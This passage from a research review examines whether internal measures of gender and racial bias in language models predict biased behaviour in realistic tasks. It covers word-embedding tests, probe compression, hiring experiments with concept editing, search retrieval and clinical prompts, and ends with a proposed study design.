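*s*(*w*) = average similarity to male words − average similarity to female words

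The WEAT score is the average *s* of one set of words, such as career words, minus the average *s* of another, such as family words, divided by the standard deviation. A positive score here means career words are closer to male words.

The researchers raised and lowered the bias in English and Spanish word embeddings by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors. They then used each version to train systems that resolve pronouns or detect hate speech, and measured how much accuracy differed between groups. Across hundreds of trained models, embedding bias, as measured by WEAT, did not consistently correlate with these accuracy gaps. WEAT correlated moderately with the gap in pronoun resolution for word2vec embeddings but not for fastText ones. For English hate speech, the gap in one of the two accuracy measures correlated positively with WEAT when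 the researchers had moved the vectors and negatively when they had changed the text.

Part of the mismatch came from the choice of words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the application tests. The correlation was then moderate to high for pronoun bias, but still low or absent for hate speech. Even embeddings with a WEAT score of zero, meaning no measured bias, produced a pronoun system with an accuracy gap of about 0.1 in F1, which runs from 0 to 1.

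### How easily a probe can extract gender

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, got more encouraging results from RoBERTa. They fine-tuned it to predict occupations from biographies or to resolve pronouns, using either the original training data or one of several debiased versions. They scored the model's internal representations by compression, which is how much a probe on the activations shortens a description of the gender labels. Compression is higher when gender is easier to extract.

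For pronouns, compression accounted for 82% of the variation in the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, while a version of WEAT adapted to transformers accounted for 25%. For occupations, compression was only weakly related to most measures of bias until the researchers retrained the final classification layer on the original, biased data and kept the rest of the model unchanged.

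The table shows averages for the occupation models. The bias score, ideally zero, is the correlation across professions between the share of women in a profession and the gap in how often the model correctly recognizes women and men who work in it.

| Training data | Compression | Bias | Bias after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
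| Balanced by removing examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gender words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Removing examples seemed to cut the bias by more than half, but nearly all of it returned when the model was given a new final layer. The compression score had been only slightly lower than for the original data, which was an early sign that the bias could return. This is the best evidence that an internal measurement can reveal what a test of outputs misses. It matters most to people who plan to reuse a debiased model for another task.

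The pronoun models form two clusters, so although compression clearly distinguished two kinds of training, the 82% is weak evidence that it could rank a varied set of models. Models trained with counterfactual augmentation had a compression of about 1.5 and a gap of about 2.4 points, while the others had a compression of about 2 and a gap of about 7 points.

The probes also measured different things in the two tasks. In the pronoun task, the probe predicted the stereotypical gender of a profession with the pronoun hidden. In the occupation task, it predicted the gender of a real person, which words like "she" and "husband" often reveal. A RoBERTa with random weights had a compression of 5.61 on the biographies, higher than the trained model's 4.12. There is no particular reason to expect a score that mostly reflects explicit gender words to predict stereotyping, which may be why the pronoun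 results were better.

Compression also depends on the text used to measure it. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) measured compression in the occupation models on WinoBias sentences instead of biographies, and the relationship between compression and occupation bias disappeared. This would be a problem for anyone who wants to measure a model once and forecast its behaviour in new applications.

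An earlier survey, *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), fine-tuned five language models on the same biographies. Some bias measures correlated strongly with the resulting occupation bias, and CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly. But with five models, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

### Short tests and longer texts

Circuit studies mostly choose components by their effect on a short test, so they also depend on whether short tests predict behaviour in longer texts. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested this with outputs alone. They compared two short tests, WinoBias questions and the next word after phrases like "accountant is", with three longer tasks:

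- a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a given occupation
- a profile of an imaginary software user with that occupation
- a paragraph about such a person for someone learning English.

They used 40 occupations and generated at least 30 texts per occupation for each task. They then calculated three scores, each an average over occupations (or over sentences, for WinoBias):

stereotype = P(stereotypical gender) − P(opposite gender)

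neutrality = |P(male) − P(female)|

skew = P(male) − P(female)

The same model can do well on one score and badly on another. Half of the occupations are mostly male and half mostly female, so a model that always wrote about men would have an ideal stereotype score of 0 but the worst possible neutrality and skew scores, both 1.

Among three sizes of Llama 2, the 13B model was the least biased on the short test by all three scores. On the three longer tasks, it was the least biased in two of nine comparisons (three scores for each task), while a model picked at random would average three. Results for four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM were similar. The longer tasks also gave conflicting results, so a bedtime-story test would be a poor substitute for a user-profile test.

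The revised version of *Bias in Language Models* reports no significant correlation between the short tests and the longer tasks. This doesn't show that the two are unrelated. With the seven models in the 2024 version, for example, only a correlation above about 0.75 would be significant. Still, the result fits what Bouchouchi and colleagues found with similar tasks, where fine-tuning reduced bias in reading exercises but not in bedtime stories. A component that strongly affects the word after "The nurse said that" may have much less effect in a story.

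More recent models show a similar gap between associations and decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with upper-class and common Chilean surnames. When the models had to divide 100 points between status levels, they gave upper-class surnames 6 to 62 more high-status points than common ones. But when they scored otherwise identical applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, the surname made almost no difference. The correlation between the two effects across models was 0.20 (*p* = 0.63).

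With eight models, that figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The decisions also varied too little to test prediction properly, because five of the eight models showed hardly any bias to predict. In those five, the effect of the surname was demonstrably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The study therefore gives stronger support to the claim that a model can have a stereotyped association without acting on it than to the claim that stronger associations carry no extra risk. It also measured associations from the models' answers, not their activations.

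### Hiring decisions with realistic details

Tests of hiring bias usually give the model short, tidy job applications. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that adding ordinary details from a real hiring process can produce a bias that does not appear in simpler tests.

They gave models real résumés from information-technology workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. Only the name and pronouns changed, to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the main results average over all four. In the simple version, the gaps in interview rates between groups were about 2 percentage points or less in the four open-weight models. The realistic version added an employer's name, such as Meta or General Motors, and text about its culture from its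 careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

These details produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included the description of Meta and they answered only yes or no. Asking the models to reason first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also asked them to be highly selective.

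Every significant gap favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting the diversity language on Meta's careers page, a possible cause, left the gaps about the same size. The models' written reasoning did not help detect the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet reached opposite decisions on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's race or gender, and its explanations never mentioned either.

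The direction of the gaps is a problem for forecasting behaviour from internal stereotypes. Gemma-3-12B was one of the models that favoured Black job candidates, yet Tripathy and Buckmann could turn its mortgage approvals into denials by steering it towards the average for Black-associated names. Mortgages and job applications are different tasks, but a hiring forecast based on the mortgage experiment would have got the direction of the gap wrong.

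### Editing race and gender out of the decision

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the bias from the four open-weight models with affine concept editing. They computed race and gender directions from a separate set of short, artificial decision scenarios, such as loan applications, and scaled each direction by how much the activations normally vary. At every layer and word position, they set each activation's value along these directions to the midpoint between the two groups.

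The remaining gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the résumé gave no name and the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network. Without the edit, models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A college can indicate more than race, but directions learned from explicit racial cues removed most of this gap too. By contrast, Nguyen and Tan's edit for university admissions had failed when they changed only the layout of the application.

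The table shows the cost in general knowledge, measured by MMLU, and the share of candidates that each model accepted in the realistic version.

| Model | MMLU | Candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

MMLU scores fell only slightly, except in Gemma-3 12B, where they fell by 3.7 points. Setting the directions to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

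The edit made Gemma-3 12B fairer, but it also made the model more lenient, which shows in acceptance rates but not in MMLU scores. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that alone can't explain this model's 13.5-point rise. If two groups of equal size have acceptance rates 12 points apart, moving both to a rate somewhere in between can change the average by at most 6 points. Correcting race and gender together might double that, which is still too little. An employer using the edited model would have to interview a quarter more people.

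### Why a successful edit is not a forecast

Karvonen and Marks provide the strongest evidence in this literature that an edit built from simple texts can work in a realistic task. Their main experiments don't test whether an internal score predicts bias. The edit worked in all four models, and it would have removed the race information whether a model relied on it heavily or hardly at all. When the researchers added company details, the hiring gap grew severalfold but each model's race and gender directions stayed the same, so the existence of these directions can't explain which prompts were harmful.

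In an exploratory appendix, they tried to predict bias from internal measurements. They estimated how much each dictionary feature about a quarter of the way through the model contributed to the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits. Models with more race and gender features near the top of this ranking seemed to show more bias in the realistic setting. But they had few models and many ways to run the analysis, so they warn that selective choices could have produced the pattern. When they tried to predict which anti-discrimination instructions would fail, the results were inconsistent.

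### Gender in search results

Search engines are another realistic test because a small difference in score can change which documents people see. Many use dense retrieval, in which a model turns the query and each document into vectors and ranks the documents by how well their vectors match the query's. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) studied five small models of this kind, using 118 gender-neutral queries and documents in male, female and neutral versions that were otherwise the same.

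Activation patching showed that the gender signal was already present in the word embeddings. In the two models described in detail, a few attention heads in the last two layers carried it into the document's final vector. In a third model, MiniLM, the effect was spread over more heads. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages reduced the differences between the versions' scores, which is good evidence that the heads contribute to those differences.

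However, in comparisons with the neutral version, this ablation did not help with the documents that had the largest differences. In many of these cases, the neutral word also appeared in the query, as with "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?" The same heads also help match query words to document words, which is a search engine's main function. The heads were therefore poor predictors of which documents would have the largest differences, and some of those differences reflected legitimate word matching rather than bias.

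Steering the heads favoured female or male versions, depending on the direction. Steering the embeddings in either direction shrank the differences, possibly because it only added noise. Chen and colleagues warn that steering could also disturb word matching, so anyone using it would need to check that the search results remain relevant.

### Patient demographics in clinical tasks

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, tested a simple clinical task and then more realistic ones. They first asked OLMo-7B-Instruct to invent patients with particular conditions. It made 94% of patients with multiple sclerosis female, compared with about 76% in US studies.

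Gender was easy to locate. The researchers took the MLP activation for "Male" in "The patient is Male", doubled it, and inserted it at the name of the disease in layer 18. Every patient the model then invented with multiple sclerosis was male, and the quality of the text changed little. Without doubling, the same activation had almost no effect. But activations from the word "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, raised the share of women among colon cancer patients from 8% to 96% without amplification. Race was more spread out. Patching affected it in layer 4 and in layers 18 to 20, and worked better when the researchers patched several neighbouring layers together.

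For the realistic test, they took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, removed the words that revealed gender, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. They then assigned a gender or race by patching, and compared the results with those from stating it in the prompt. The table shows the difference in the share of patients judged to be at risk.

| Comparison | Assigned by patching | Stated in the prompt |
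|---|---|---|
| Female minus male | 3.5 ± 2.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Black minus white | 8.3 ± 5.8 points | 4.3 points |

The two methods agree on the direction of both effects and nearly agree on the size of the gender effect. This is encouraging, but patching here is another way of giving the model the patient's gender or race, and it doesn't provide a score that an auditor could use to predict the gap. The patched activations were also twice their natural strength. Since doctors diagnose depression more often in women, some of the gender difference may reflect real base rates.

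Success on the simple task does not reliably predict success in realistic use either. When Ahsan and Wallace later ablated race features in two other models, the patients the models invented became much less stereotyped, but the models' answers about real clinical notes hardly changed.

### A study that would test prediction

No published study seems to measure bias inside a varied set of modern language models and test whether the measurements predict a gap between groups in a realistic task. The hiring experiment would be a good basis for one, because its gaps vary between models and prompts and are large enough to predict.

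The internal score has to contain something that a simple output test doesn't. Swapping all of a model's race information on a simple prompt would mostly reproduce the small gap already visible in its answers. A more useful score might look for effects that cancel. Suppose one component raises the logit difference between "yes" and "no" by 0.3 for Black candidates and another lowers it by 0.3. The output gap is zero, but a new company description might weaken only one of them. A score that captures this is the sum of the absolute indirect effects,

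score = |*e*₁| + |*e*₂| + … + |*e*ₙ|

where each *e* is the effect of swapping one component's activation between paired applicants at natural strength. It could forecast the size of a gap but not which group would benefit. The same score for an irrelevant change, such as a different name from the same group, would show how much of it is specific to race.

Researchers would calculate the score on simple prompts, then measure interview gaps on realistic prompts, using employers and occupations that were not used to choose the score. They should finalize the prompts and the analysis before running the models, as Abdullah X did.

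The number of models is the main practical obstacle. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes about 29 models, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 85. Several versions of the same base model would count for less than the same number of unrelated models. Noisy measurements make this harder, because

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of gap)

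If the true correlation is 0.6 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, for example, the observed correlation will be only about 0.38. Unstable circuits, like those Chandna and colleagues found, would therefore make forecasts less accurate even if the underlying relationship were strong.

Comparing prompts within each model would require fewer models. Researchers could write a hundred combinations of employer, job and selectivity, and test whether those with larger gaps have higher scores. They could also apply edits of different strengths, with edits to unrelated features as a control, and check whether larger falls in the score come with larger falls in the gap.

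Researchers should also compare the internal score with forecasts that take less work, such as the output gap on simple prompts or on a small sample of realistic ones. If the score predicts biased behaviour no better than a test on 50 résumés with a real company description attached, an auditor would do better to test more résumés.
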